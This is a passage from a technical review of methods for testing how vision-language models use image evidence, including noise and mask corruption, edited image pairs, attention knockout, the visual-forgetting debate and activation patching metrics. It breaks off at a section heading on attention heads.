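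Lan and colleagues conclude from the modest losses under partial degradation that benchmark accuracy overstates how much models rely on visual detail. The masks alone give limited support for this, because a picture that is three quarters black may still show the object in the remaining quarter. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem. That study divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and greyed out 25% of the cells, then added more to reach 50% and 75%. Across twelve benchmarks, 48.1% of Qwen-3B's answers and 65.0% of LLaVA-7B's stayed the same at every level. An unchanged answer could come from the remaining cells or from the text prior. Text-only accuracy was 34.8% for Qwen-3B and 34.2% for LLaVA-7B, so the prior could account for a good part of the unchanged answers.

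### Noise inside the model

Activation patching requires a run in which the model answers incorrectly, so that restoring a state can recover the correct answer. The easiest way to get one is to add noise to the image tokens. Liu and colleagues still did this in 2026, adding Gaussian noise at three standard deviations to every image token, which reduced accuracy to chance. The method works for any picture, requires no second image and leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

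Adding independent noise to the image tokens gives every later layer inputs unlike any from training. During training, the language model only receives image tokens produced by the encoder and projector. In these tokens, for example, neighbouring patches resemble each other and some dimensions rise and fall together, and the noise breaks these patterns. The model may then answer incorrectly because the visual information is gone or because the noise has disrupted its processing. Restoring a component's clean state can fix either problem, so the component may appear to carry visual information when restoring it has only repaired some of the damage. Patching can even activate a route that the model does not use on ordinary images.

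Golovanevsky and colleagues argue against using noise in vision-language models because it creates unnatural images and makes patching results unreliable. Zhang and Nanda had already shown that noise could produce illusory patching results in text models, and recommended replacing words with related words instead. Golovanevsky and colleagues' method, NOTICE, does the equivalent for images by using "semantic image pairs", two natural images whose labels differ in one property. The pairs came from three datasets: scenes labelled by subject, verb and object; objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings; and faces with different emotions. Each question offered both labels as options ("Is this person feeling happy or angry?"), so the second image had its own correct answer.

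Noise had pointed only to BLIP's last layers, while the pairs also pointed to the middle ones. Golovanevsky and colleagues defend the pairs by noting that swapping words in the question produced similar patterns, as did pairs made with an image generator. The semantic methods therefore agree with one another, but this doesn't prove that they are right, because nobody knows the true mechanism. The sample was also selective, because they kept 500 questions per task that BLIP answered correctly, and on the subject-verb-object data BLIP was correct only 16.1% of the time.

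Different corruptions can lead to the same conclusion. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* tested this on Qwen3-VL-4B by giving the model a corrupted image while restoring the text tokens' hidden states from the normal run. This recovered about 95% of answers to questions about spatial relations and object location, whether the corrupted image was noise, black or white. On recognition questions, it recovered 81.9% with noise and 91.7% with black or white. The text tokens carried most of the visual information in every case, but the type of corruption changed the estimate for recognition questions by about ten points. None of these images supports a competing answer, so their agreement is weak evidence about what an edited image would show.

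### Average activations

A gentler way to remove information is to replace activations with an average. *Evidence-RL* (2026) makes the fullest case for this. It describes a training method that rewards a model for correct answers that depend on the relevant part of the image. To test an answer $y$, the method takes the image tokens covering a region $\Omega$, replaces them with the mean of neighbouring tokens, and measures how much the answer's log-probability drops:

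$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi(y \mid I, q) - \log \pi(y \mid \tilde I_{\setminus\Omega}, q)$$

It then does the same for three other regions of equal area. The drop should be larger for the chosen region if the answer depends on it, but similar for all four if the model is merely sensitive to having tokens replaced. On counting questions, the drop averaged 2.57 for regions containing the relevant object and 0.64 for the others.

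If each token is a sum, $h = b + e$, where $e$ is the evidence relevant to the answer and $b$ is a baseline that fits the surrounding image, an ideal intervention removes $e$ and keeps $b$. Replacing the token with the mean of its neighbours comes close to this, because the mean is roughly $b$ plus a small error. Setting the token to zero also removes $b$, which introduces a disturbance unrelated to the evidence, and replacing it with noise introduces a random disturbance. In a test of how well each replacement discriminated, where 0.5 is chance, the mean scored 0.669, zero 0.641 and noise 0.629.

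The mean's lead is small, and the argument explains only part of it. The derivation adds noise to the baseline $b$, but the experiment replaced the entire token with noise, which removed $b$ too. The argument therefore supports preferring the mean to zero more strongly than it supports ranking zero above noise.

*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) also favours the mean. It compared averages, zeros, Gaussian noise and randomly chosen activations from real image tokens as replacements in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the average best preserved the model's normal behaviour in the early layers. It aimed to find computation that a model can skip, so the best replacement was the one that changed the model's behaviour least. A small change is ambiguous when measuring dependence, because the model may not need the specific information or the average may have preserved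 enough of it.

### A different natural image

Swapping in another real image keeps the model on familiar inputs but changes many details at once. To address this, Lotfinia and colleagues swapped each X-ray with two others, one from a patient with the opposite label for the finding and one from a patient with the same label.

Swapping in an image with the opposite label does not, by itself, show whether a model is responding to the finding or just to a different image. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap, but it also changed 25.7% after a same-label swap, when the correct answer had not changed. The finding itself therefore accounts for about 23 points, less than half of the opposite-label figure. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers with the opposite label and 13.6% with the same label, so it responded to the change of image,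 but there is no clear sign that it responded to the finding.

An even simpler control is to use the same image twice. De Curtò and colleagues did this because commercial services can return different answers to identical requests. One model changed its action 79% of the time when it received the real frame again and 77% of the time when a grey frame replaced it, so the grey-frame result does not show that the model relied on the image.

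### Edited images

Semantic image pairs like those in NOTICE also change more than one fact. A photograph of a goat on grass and one of a puppy on grass have different grass, lighting and framing. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) make this objection in *V-SEAM* and edit the original photograph instead. They use GPT-4o to change one term in a question, such as "red" to "green" in "Is the object red?" A segmentation tool then outlines the relevant object, and an image editor repaints only that area. They inspected the results by hand and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had extended outside the area.

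They applied this to 12,647 questions about objects, attributes and relations, using LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. In both models, information about objects was combined with the text in earlier layers than information about attributes or relations. Adding noise to the whole image could not have shown this difference, because it destroys all three kinds at once. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) similarly pairs an image that has an altered colour with its ordinary counterpart.

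Wang, Hu and Jiang kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on the original image and answered differently on the edited one. This makes patching results easier to interpret, since there is always a lost answer to restore. But it also removes every case in which the edit didn't change the model's answer, so the remaining questions can't be used to measure how often models depend on the edited fact.

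Lan and colleagues kept those cases and found they were common. They used an image generator to replace the object named in a POPE question with an unrelated one, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. After manual checks they had 117 images, and the correct answer for each had changed from "yes" to "no". Models still answered "yes" for 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of them. With so few images, each rate is uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way, so the ranking of models with similar rates is unreliable. The finding that models often still answer "yes" is much more secure, although traces of the original object could have survived some edits.

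Their results also show how much it matters what replaces the object:

| Share of "yes" answers | Original | Object's pixels black | Box around object black | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its silhouette. A black box hides the silhouette, but the object could still be behind it. Swapping the object for something else gives direct evidence that it is gone. Qwen3-VL-32B appears to hardly use the object when tested only by blacking out its pixels, yet it changed most of its answers when the swapped image contradicted them.

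Edited images differ from mean replacement in the same way. Suppose a researcher replaces the green square's tokens with the average of their neighbours. The correct count is then unclear, because the new tokens represent neither a green square nor its clear absence. The encoder may also have spread information about the colour green into the neighbouring tokens, in which case averaging would put some of it back. If the probability of "two" falls, the region mattered, but the fall could be due to the square's colour, shape or position. With the recoloured image, the correct count is one, and the researcher can check that the model gives that answer. The encoder also processes the edited image normally.

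Mean replacement is faster than editing images. *Evidence-RL* scores many sampled answers per question during training, so generating and checking an edited photograph for each region would be far too slow. Mean replacement also works where no sensible edit exists, as with a patch of background. It is good for finding which regions matter, but an edited image is better for estimating how much an answer depends on a particular fact, and through which pathway.

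### Building a pair

1. **Choose the fact and both answers.** Keep the wording of the question identical for both images, and write down the correct answer for each before running the model. In the example, the fact is the colour of one square and the answers are "two" and "one".

2. **Change only that fact.** If a program drew the scene, redraw it with one value changed. For a photograph, restrict the edit to the object's outline and inspect the result. Image generators can introduce flaws of their own, such as the extra fingers that Golovanevsky and colleagues mention.

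3. **Match the resolution and the token count.** Patching works position by position, so the positions in the two runs have to correspond. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of text models, excluded every pair whose token counts differed for this reason. Compare the counts after the model's own preprocessing, since resizing can alter them.

4. **Run each image alone and keep the pair only if the model answers both correctly.** It is not enough for the original answer to disappear. If the model moves from "two" to "seven", the edit disrupted it, and a patching result would be hard to interpret. For yes-or-no questions the two rules nearly coincide, because losing "yes" usually means answering "no". Report how many pairs fail, because the results apply only to questions on which the model can perceive the fact.

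5. **Add controls and use both directions.** Run the original twice to measure ordinary variation. Make a second edit of similar size that leaves the answer unchanged, as Osaka and colleagues did when they recoloured an object outside the quadrant. Then treat each image in turn as the real one, so that a general preference for "two" over "one" does not pass for an effect of the image.

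## Cutting access to the image during answer generation

Changing the picture shows whether an answer depends on it. To find out when a model stops depending on the picture, researchers can leave the picture unchanged and block later tokens from attending to the image tokens, usually with a method called attention knockout. In the running example, you could let the model process the question about green objects as usual, block its access to the image tokens after it has written ten words, and see whether it still answers "two".

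### How attention knockout works

At each layer, token $i$ computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every token $j$ it may attend to, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Knockout adds minus infinity to chosen scores before this step:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}+M_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+M_{ik}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if the link from } i \text{ to } j \text{ is cut} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

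A cut link gets an attention weight of exactly zero, and the other weights grow until they sum to one again. Suppose the token that predicts the count gives 0.30 of its attention to the image, 0.20 to the question and 0.50 to the text written so far. After the cut, these weights become 0, 0.29 and 0.71. The cut therefore removes the image input and also increases the weight on the question and the earlier text.

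The cut does not change anything the model has already computed, so the cached keys and values of the question and earlier words still contain any information from the image that they had before.

### Where and when to cut

Osaka and colleagues control the cut with two numbers, a layer $\ell$ and a count of answer tokens $\tau$. Answer tokens lose access to the image in layer $\ell$ and above, or in every layer once the model has written $\tau$ tokens. A layer cutoff applies from the first answer token onward, so only a token cutoff can show what happens late in a response. They can also block the question tokens' access to the image separately.

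Other researchers delete the image's entries from the KV cache partway through a response. If the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers, this has the same effect on the output as a knockout in every layer from that token onward. Two other interventions sound similar but remove more:

| Intervention | What loses access to the image | Where image information can remain |
|---|---|---|
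| Answer-side knockout from a layer | Answer tokens, in that layer and above | Lower layers; cached states of the question |
| Answer-side knockout from a token | All later tokens, in every layer | Cached states of the question and of the text already written |
| Deleting the image's KV entries | The same tokens as in the row above | The same places as in the row above |
| Dropping image tokens at a layer before generation starts | Question and answer tokens, in that layer and above | Lower layers, and what the text took from them |
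| Rerunning the written text without the image | Every token, from the start | Only the words |

Suppose the trace contains "a green circle" and the question's hidden states also encode a green square. The model still has access to both facts after a knockout, but only to the circle when it is rerun without the image.

### Knockout loss and the meaning of zero

Osaka and colleagues define the knockout loss as the drop in accuracy that the cut causes:

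$$\Delta_{KO} = A_{base} - A_{KO}$$

The baseline run must be identical except for the cut. For example, if the question's tokens are also blocked from the image in the run with the cut, they must be blocked in the baseline too. A positive loss means that access to the image was helping at that point.

A loss of zero is harder to interpret. Some answers may have become wrong while as many others became right. The model may have had the information in its cached states, or it may have switched to another route in response to the cut (compensation). The sample may also be too small to detect a change. If none of 100 answers changes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of change still reaches 3.6%.

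*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* reports that blocking the final token's access to the image in Qwen3-VL-4B changed accuracy on natural photographs by between −1.5 and +3.6 percentage points, depending on the task. Yet patching experiments on the same model showed that the final token normally receives information from the image when the model names an object. Blocking the question tokens' access to the image instead lowered accuracy by 34.9 points on spatial relations, 18.3 on object location and 2.7 on recognition.

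### Information that arrives through other tokens

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) explains how a fact can reach the answer after the direct link is cut. Tokens between the source and the answer have already attended to the source, and the final token can still attend to them, so they relay the information in two steps instead of one.

Their experiment used 250 yes-or-no questions and Qwen3-VL-8B. They blocked the final token's access to one stretch of the prompt at a time, in all 36 layers, and placed the question either after or before the image. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

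| What the final token could not read | Question after image | Question before image |
|---|---|---|
| The question | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| The image | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| Random text of the same length as a control | −0.8 | +0.4 |

When the question comes after the image, the text-mediated pathway is still open, so the zero in the middle row doesn't mean that the image was irrelevant. When the question comes first, its tokens cannot attend to the image, so the final token has to get more of the image information directly.

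Abhinandan and colleagues use relays to explain why cutting a link that the model uses lowers accuracy only partway, but accuracy had little room to fall. Before any cut, it was 58.8% with the question last and 57.6% with it first, and guessing on yes-or-no questions gives about 50%. A loss of 9.6 points erased the model's whole advantage over guessing. Cutting the relay tokens' access to the image as well lowered accuracy by 20.4 points with the question first, to about 37%. That is worse than guessing, so the wider cut probably disrupted the model as well as removing information.

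### Direct answers and reasoning answers

Osaka and colleagues got most of their findings about timing from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers. They asked it to count objects of one colour in generated scenes and objects in real photographs from the TallyQA dataset. The model either gave only the number or first reasoned step by step in at most 120 words.

When the model answered directly, blocking the answer's tokens from accessing the image caused no observed loss on either task, at any layer cutoff. Blocking the question's tokens did cause a loss, unless the block started above about layer 44 for the generated scenes or layer 24 for the photographs. By those depths, the question's tokens had apparently taken in the image information needed for a direct answer.

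Reasoning answers lost 24 to 28 points of accuracy on a set of 50 generated scenes when access to the image was cut from the start of the reply. The exact loss depended on how the software batched the runs. Cutting access after the model had written 32 tokens reduced the loss by about a third, and after 64 tokens the loss was small. On the photographs, the loss had faded by 32 tokens. A smaller model from another family, InternVL3-14B, showed the same contrast between formats on generated scenes.

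The model can answer directly without access to the image during generation, but it needs that access when it reasons, probably because the two formats require different facts. A direct answer requires a count, which the model can work out while it processes the question. A trace such as "a green circle, a yellow star and a green square" requires the colour of each object at the moment of writing, and the question's hidden states may not hold all of these colours. This explanation remains a guess because the experiment does not show where the count is stored.

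The instruction to reason does not cause the loss by itself, since the loss disappeared when Osaka and colleagues kept that instruction but forced the reply to open with the answer. However, they did not separate the effect of reasoning from that of length. A longer response has more steps at which cutting access to the image can interfere.

The loss of accuracy also does not show that reasoning helped. On the photographs, reasoning with full access to the image was no more accurate than answering directly, and with the cut it was less accurate. On a new set of 100 generated scenes, the cut only lowered the accuracy of reasoning to that of direct answers.

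### Putting the facts into text

If the model retrieves colours from the image while answering, then cutting access to the image should not harm its answers when the colours are supplied in words. Osaka and colleagues tested this with three kinds of description placed before the question. The complete description listed every object's colour, shape and position but did not give the count. The partial description was the same list without the colours. The third was an unrelated text with as many tokens as the complete description.

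With the complete description, cutting access to the image did not change accuracy on the generated scenes at any point tested. The other two texts did not prevent a loss of accuracy, so the effect depended on the text's content rather than its length. The same held for questions about colours in real photographs, but that test is weaker because the complete description contained the answer. The test also required blocking the question's tokens from accessing the image, since otherwise there was hardly any loss of accuracy for the description to prevent.

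An earlier reply can also limit the loss when access to the image is cut. In the two-step task, where the first reply names a quadrant and the second question asks for a count within it, Osaka and colleagues compared two fixed first replies of 95 tokens each. One named the colour and shape of each object in the quadrant, and the other replaced each colour with the word "visible". The loss stayed near zero only with the reply that named the colours. Both replies answered the first question correctly, so a correct earlier answer does not guarantee that the model can answer the next question without the image.

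InternVL3-14B gave the same result for earlier replies and for descriptions in the one-step task. In the two-step task, its losses were similar under all three descriptions, so the effect of a description is less well established outside the main model.

### Before and after the model writes the colours

A reasoning model writes its own description of the image while answering. Responses state the relevant facts at different times, so a cut after 64 tokens comes before some have mentioned any colours and after others have finished doing so. With this cut in the two-step task, responses that had already stated the needed colours gave 42 correct answers, the same as without it. Those that had stated nothing useful fell from 27 correct answers to 23.

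Osaka and colleagues therefore chose a separate cutoff for each response. They cut access to the image either just before the model wrote the first colour it needed or after the text contained enough to work out the count. The early cut lowered the score by 16.7 points, while the late cut did not lower it. A KV swap at the same two stages gave a similar pattern.

The result fits the idea that written facts replace the image, but two other differences could contribute: once the model has written the colours, the response is nearer its end, and the model may already have settled on an answer. The rule for deciding when a response contained enough information also relied on the true colours, and the researchers developed it on the same images without an independent annotator. The visible words don't fully explain the result either, since replaying an identical opening gave different losses depending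 on whether the question's tokens had access to the image.

When the question's tokens also had no access to the image, the early cut lowered the score by 29.0 points and the late cut by 1.4. In this condition, with the cut at 64 tokens, the model stated in 43 of its 67 wrong responses that the quadrant held only the object from the first question. The size of such a loss reflects a particular kind of error and does not measure how much visual information the model had kept.

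### The dispute over visual forgetting

Researchers had known for some time that removing the image late in generation reduces accuracy only slightly, and the first to report this saw it as a defect. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) divided the reasoning traces of QVQ-72B into eighths. They kept the text up to each boundary, cleared the KV cache, and had the model finish the reasoning without the image. They used mathematical problems with pictures, after discarding the 30.9% that the model could solve from the text alone. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20%. When it was removed at the midpoint, the model scored 40.9, compared with 43.1 in the normal run.

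Sun and colleagues concluded that the model had come to rely too much on its own text, which they called visual forgetting. To counter it, they reinsert a compressed copy of the image partway through the reasoning trace.

The same numbers support a more favourable reading, that the model had already written down what it needed. The experiment's design makes this reading quite strong, because the rerun started from an empty cache and no hidden state carried over information from the image. The model had only text, and it had failed to solve these problems from the question alone. Most of the visual evidence it used must therefore have been in the first half of the trace, unless that half already contained the answer.

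Small losses from late cuts cannot settle the dispute. If the trace describes the yellow star as green, a model that never checks the image again will answer "three" with or without access, so the cut has no effect even though another look would have helped. The cut also has no effect when the trace is right and another look is unnecessary. Putting the image back is a better test, because it should correct errors only if forgetting caused them.

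Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tried this with three reasoning models. They first stopped traces early and asked for an answer. As the traces got longer, accuracy rose, then levelled off or declined. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2% below its peak. When they reinserted the image at four points along the trace, final accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. They take this as evidence that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause of the decline.

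The gain suggests that some traces contain mistakes that a second look at the image can fix. But the gain is small, and part of it may come from prompting the model to check. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image", which adds no visual information, also helped, though less.

Late dependence on the image also varies greatly by task, as Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) showed in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*. They deleted the image's KV entries in eight models after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the scores on a benchmark of visual logic puzzles and on one of misleading images were:

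| Image entries deleted | LogicVista (logic puzzles) | HallusionBench (misleading images) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 51.6 | 75.7 |
| After 50 tokens | 27.9 | 74.2 |
| After 100 tokens | 35.5 | 75.5 |
| After 200 tokens | 46.0 | 75.6 |
| After 300 tokens | 47.5 | 75.6 |

Sammani and Deligiannis find that removing the image after about 200 tokens generally lowers performance only slightly. Their figures partly reflect responses that had finished before the removal. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-4B's normal responses averaged 109 tokens, so a removal at 200 tokens usually came after the response had ended. On the logic puzzles, many of the 32B model's responses were still in progress at 200 tokens, and removing the image then lowered its score by 5.6 points. Osaka and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing conclusions only from cutoffs that affected every response.

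Sammani and Deligiannis also dropped the image tokens from the upper layers before generation began. Removing them from the last five layers made little difference in most cases. On a mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.3 normally, 70.5 without them in the last ten layers and 52.1 without them in the last fifteen. This removal affects the question's tokens as well as the answer's, so the drop could come from either. Removing the image tokens from more layers can also make responses longer. On HallusionBench, dropping them from the last fifteen layers raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average response length from 109 to 268 tokens, while its score fell from 74.6 to 68.0.

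Together, the cutting experiments support the view that the evidence is already in the text, at least for models that have described the picture correctly. They do not rule out a real defect in cases where the description is wrong or the problem requires looking at the picture repeatedly, and the logic puzzles may be such cases.

### Why attention weights are no substitute

Much of the evidence for a defect comes from measuring the model's attention to the image. Jin and colleagues plotted the attention weights in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, found that they shifted from the image towards the model's own text, and suggested that this limits the model's ability to check its reasoning against the image. *Remember-R1* (2026) describes a training method meant to counter forgetting, and uses the share of attention on image tokens as evidence that the method works. That share declined over the response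 with and without the training.

Some of this decline occurs because the attention weights must sum to one, and the number of text tokens grows while the number of image tokens stays fixed. Suppose there are 200 image tokens and every token gets the same score. With 50 tokens of text, the image receives 80% of the attention. With 1,000 tokens of text, it receives 17%, even though the scores have not changed.

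Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, measured attention to the parts of each image that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Across three models and three benchmarks, this attention fell by 53% to 91% between the start of the trace and the end of the answer. They argue that this rules out the harmless explanation that attention simply moved to the relevant part of the picture. But it could have moved to a written description of that part. Their other main finding suggests that it sometimes does, since confident answers with little attention to the image were risky on tasks that require continued reference to the picture but harmless on symbolic tasks such as algebra. These correlations can flag answers worth checking, but they don't show that inattention caused the errors.

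Intervention experiments also show that the image's influence falls during generation. *ReMAP* (2026) describes a test that keeps the text fixed and replaces the image with a version whose patches are shuffled. On one benchmark, this changed the model's most probable next token 15.4% of the time in the first eighth of the trace and 2.4% of the time in the last eighth. The trend in attention therefore partly reflects the model's behavior. Problems arise when researchers use attention weights to decide which information matters.

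Some software saves memory by deleting the image tokens that receive the least attention from the current question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this use of attention directly in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*. They took 200 conversations, each with ten questions about one image, and divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid. For each region, they measured how much attention it received from the first question in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Then they made the region's cache entries unreadable and measured how much worse the model predicted the reference answers to the later questions.

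The correlation between attention and later usefulness was −0.103, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.147 to −0.048. Keeping the most-attended quarter, half or three quarters of the regions gave worse predictions than keeping the same number at random. Ranking regions by how much damage removing each one caused did beat random selection. Finer 8 × 8 grids gave a correlation of −0.034, while the result for 2 × 2 grids was inconclusive. Idefics3-8B, a model from another family, had negative correlations on all three grids.

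A weak correlation is not surprising in itself. If the first question is about a mug and the fourth is about a clock, the model doesn't need to attend to the clock while answering the first. It is more telling that in 152 of the 200 conversations, the region with the most attention in Qwen was the first one in the sequence. When Chen and colleagues flipped the image, the peak stayed at that position instead of following the content, and making such regions unreadable improved later predictions. So a high weight may reflect a token's place in the cache more than the picture's content.

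Attention is a better guide to the current question, but it is still unreliable about the size of an effect. In the experiments of Abhinandan and colleagues, the final token's attention to the image peaked at 0.237 with the question first and 0.094 with the question last. Blocking that attention lowered the score by 9.6 points in the first arrangement and did not lower it in the second. The weights ranked the two arrangements correctly, although they came from a different set of questions. But a reader who had only the weights would have expected some drop in the second arrangement too.

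## Patching hidden states to find where visual evidence travels

Attention knockout shows whether a model can answer without a particular link, but not whether it normally uses that link. Activation patching keeps every link and changes the information that travels along it. In the running example, a researcher copies hidden states from a run on the recoloured picture, where the correct count is one, into a run on the original, where the correct count is two. If the answer changes to "one", the copied states carried evidence that the model uses.

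### The procedure

The simplest case is a model that gives only the number, with no reasoning trace:

1. Run the model on both images with the same question, and check that it answers "two" and "one".
2. Store the hidden states from the run on the recoloured image.
3. Run the original image again, and at one layer overwrite the hidden states at chosen positions with the stored ones.
4. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
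5. Compare the answer with those from the two unpatched runs.

Each choice of layer and position requires another forward pass, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out, so a fine-grained search takes a lot of compute. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) patched each of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 pairs of runs, for a total of 230,400 patched runs.

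In Qwen3-VL, DeepStack adds encoder features to the image positions in the first three layers, which can partly undo a patch. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) warns that overwriting the image tokens only at the first layer does not last. Patching after the third layer avoids the problem.

### Restoring a state or inserting one

Patching can run in two directions. A researcher can restore a clean state in a corrupted run, for example by giving the model a noisy image and copying in the question tokens' states from a normal run. If the correct answer returns, those states hold enough information to produce it without further evidence from the image. The researcher can also insert a state from the comparison image into a normal run, where it competes with evidence for the original answer in the rest of the network.

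Suppose the image tokens and the question's tokens both encode the count, but the final token normally gets it from the image tokens. Restoring the question's states in a noisy run could recover "two", which would show that the model can use those states. Inserting question states that encode "one" into a normal run might change nothing, which would show that the model doesn't normally depend on them. In the terms defined earlier, the first experiment measures the natural indirect effect, and the second measures the total indirect effect with its sign reversed. They differ here because the evidence is redundant.

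With an edited image pair, both runs are clean, and either can receive the patch. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches in both directions to study conflicts between an image and stored knowledge, such as when the image shows a blue strawberry.

### Tokens, layers and components

A first experiment usually patches whole groups of tokens: all the image tokens, all the question tokens, or the final token. Patching a group at one layer replaces everything those tokens have accumulated so far, but they can take in information from the original image again at the next layer. Patching the group at every layer prevents this by keeping the tokens in the state they had in the other run.

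Finer patches replace only part of what a layer adds to a token, either the attention output or the output of the MLP, a small network applied to each token separately. The attention output is a sum over heads, so a single head's contribution can also be patched. Within a head, changing a token's query changes which features it attends to, changing the keys changes which positions match that query, and changing the values changes the information the head moves to the token.

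Researchers can also patch growing blocks of layers. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* replaced the image tokens' attention and MLP computations with averages, first extending the block upward from the lowest layer, then downward from the top. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy fell sharply once the blocks reached roughly layers 14 to 21. The averages also replaced the image tokens' keys and values, so the other tokens could get no picture-specific information from them in the affected layers. This did little damage in many late layers, which suggests that the text tokens already held most of the necessary visual information by then. Averaging the text tokens' computations caused damage at most depths.

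### Measuring the effect

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit difference, $\Delta$, is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Liu and colleagues use it to measure how much restoring one component helps after they add noise to the image tokens:

$$IE = \Delta_{patched} - \Delta_{corrupt}, \qquad TE = \Delta_{clean} - \Delta_{corrupt}$$

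The ratio $IE/TE$ is the fraction of the lost difference that the component restores.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* uses probabilities instead. Its restoration score measures how far a patch moves the model towards $y^*$, the correct answer for the comparison image $v^*$:

$$RS = \frac{P_{patched}(y^*) - P(y^* \mid v)}{P(y^* \mid v^*) - P(y^* \mid v)}$$

Here are some invented probabilities for the counting example, where $y^*$ is "one":

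| Run | "one" | "two" |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Recoloured image | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Original image with patched states | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The restoration score is (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.50. The same patch covers 55% of the distance between the two runs when measured by logit differences. But the model still answers "two", so a study that counts changed answers would record no effect.

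For longer answers, such as the coordinates of a box around an object, researchers measure how well the model predicts the whole correct answer. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* does this with perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text more likely. The base run uses a picture with the object painted out, and the source run uses the original. The mediation fraction is

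$$MF = \frac{P_{base} - P_{patched}}{P_{base} - P_{source}}$$

where $P$ is perplexity. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* uses the same formula with negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The choice affects the result. If the perplexities are 8 for the base run, 4 for the patched run and 2 for the source run, the fraction is 0.67 with perplexity and 0.50 with its logarithm. Values from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

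All of these ratios become unstable when the two unpatched runs barely differ, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* handles this by limiting its scores to between 0 and 1, but a reported zero can then mean that the patch pushed the model away from the expected answer.

### A score near zero with perfect accuracy

A restoration score can also be low even when the patch has moved the right information. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* describes a test in which the model had to say where a single shape was in a drawn image. The researchers replaced the image with noise and restored the question tokens' states from the normal run. The restoration score was only 0.08, but accuracy was 100%.

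The two measures used different sets of words. Accuracy compared only "top", "bottom", "left" and "right", and the correct word scored highest in all 400 cases. The restoration score used the correct word's probability among all the words the model could produce. In 399 of the 400 cases, the most probable word was "center", which left little probability for anything else. For example, if the correct word is "left" and the probabilities are 0.97 for "center", 0.01 for "left" and 0.002 for each other direction, "left" ranks above the other directions but its probability is hardly restored.

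The model preferred "center" in 184 of the 400 normal runs too, so its perfect baseline accuracy also depended on restricting the choice to four words. When the prompt listed the four options, the restoration score rose to 0.80. The model's unrestricted first choice is therefore worth reporting alongside either measure.

### Which pathway the model uses

The main experiment in the same study inserted states into normal runs to find out whether Qwen3-VL-4B uses the direct or the text-mediated pathway. Each pair of images had the same question but different correct answers, and the researchers kept only pairs for which the model got both right. They ran one image while replacing the question tokens' states at every layer with those from the other. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question's tokens the other. The table shows how often the model followed the question's tokens:

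| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Say how one object is placed relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where one object is in the image | 0.0% | 89.9% |

Patching one layer at a time showed at which layers the information moved. For questions about relations between objects, patching the image tokens changed the answer in early layers but had no effect after the middle layers, where patching the question's tokens began to change it. For naming objects, patching the image tokens changed the answer through most of the network, while patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer.

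Recognition therefore used the direct pathway, while relations used the text-mediated one. But the question's tokens also contain information about the object during recognition, since restoring their states in noise-image runs usually recovered the object's name. Inserting states into a normal run shows which of two conflicting sources determines the model's output, but the other source may still contain the answer.

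The route for locating a single object differed between photographs and drawn shapes. The researchers suggest that photographs contain distracting objects, so the model may first have to find the right one. The routes could also differ because the photograph pairs were mirror images with only "left" and "right" as answers, while the drawn shapes could also be at the top or bottom.

When a recognition prompt listed the possible answers, patching the question's tokens in the middle layers began to change which object the model named. Rewording the question without changing the task or answer format did not switch the dominant pathway. Naming a shape is perception with or without a list of options, so use of the text-mediated pathway does not show that the model is reasoning.

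The pattern mostly held in other models. InternVL3.5-4B behaved like Qwen, but LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text-mediated pathway to locate drawn shapes as well as objects in photographs. Drawn-relation answers followed the question's tokens 98% of the time in the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters, 79.5% in the one with 8 billion and 100% in the one with 32 billion.

### Narrowing the search to attention heads

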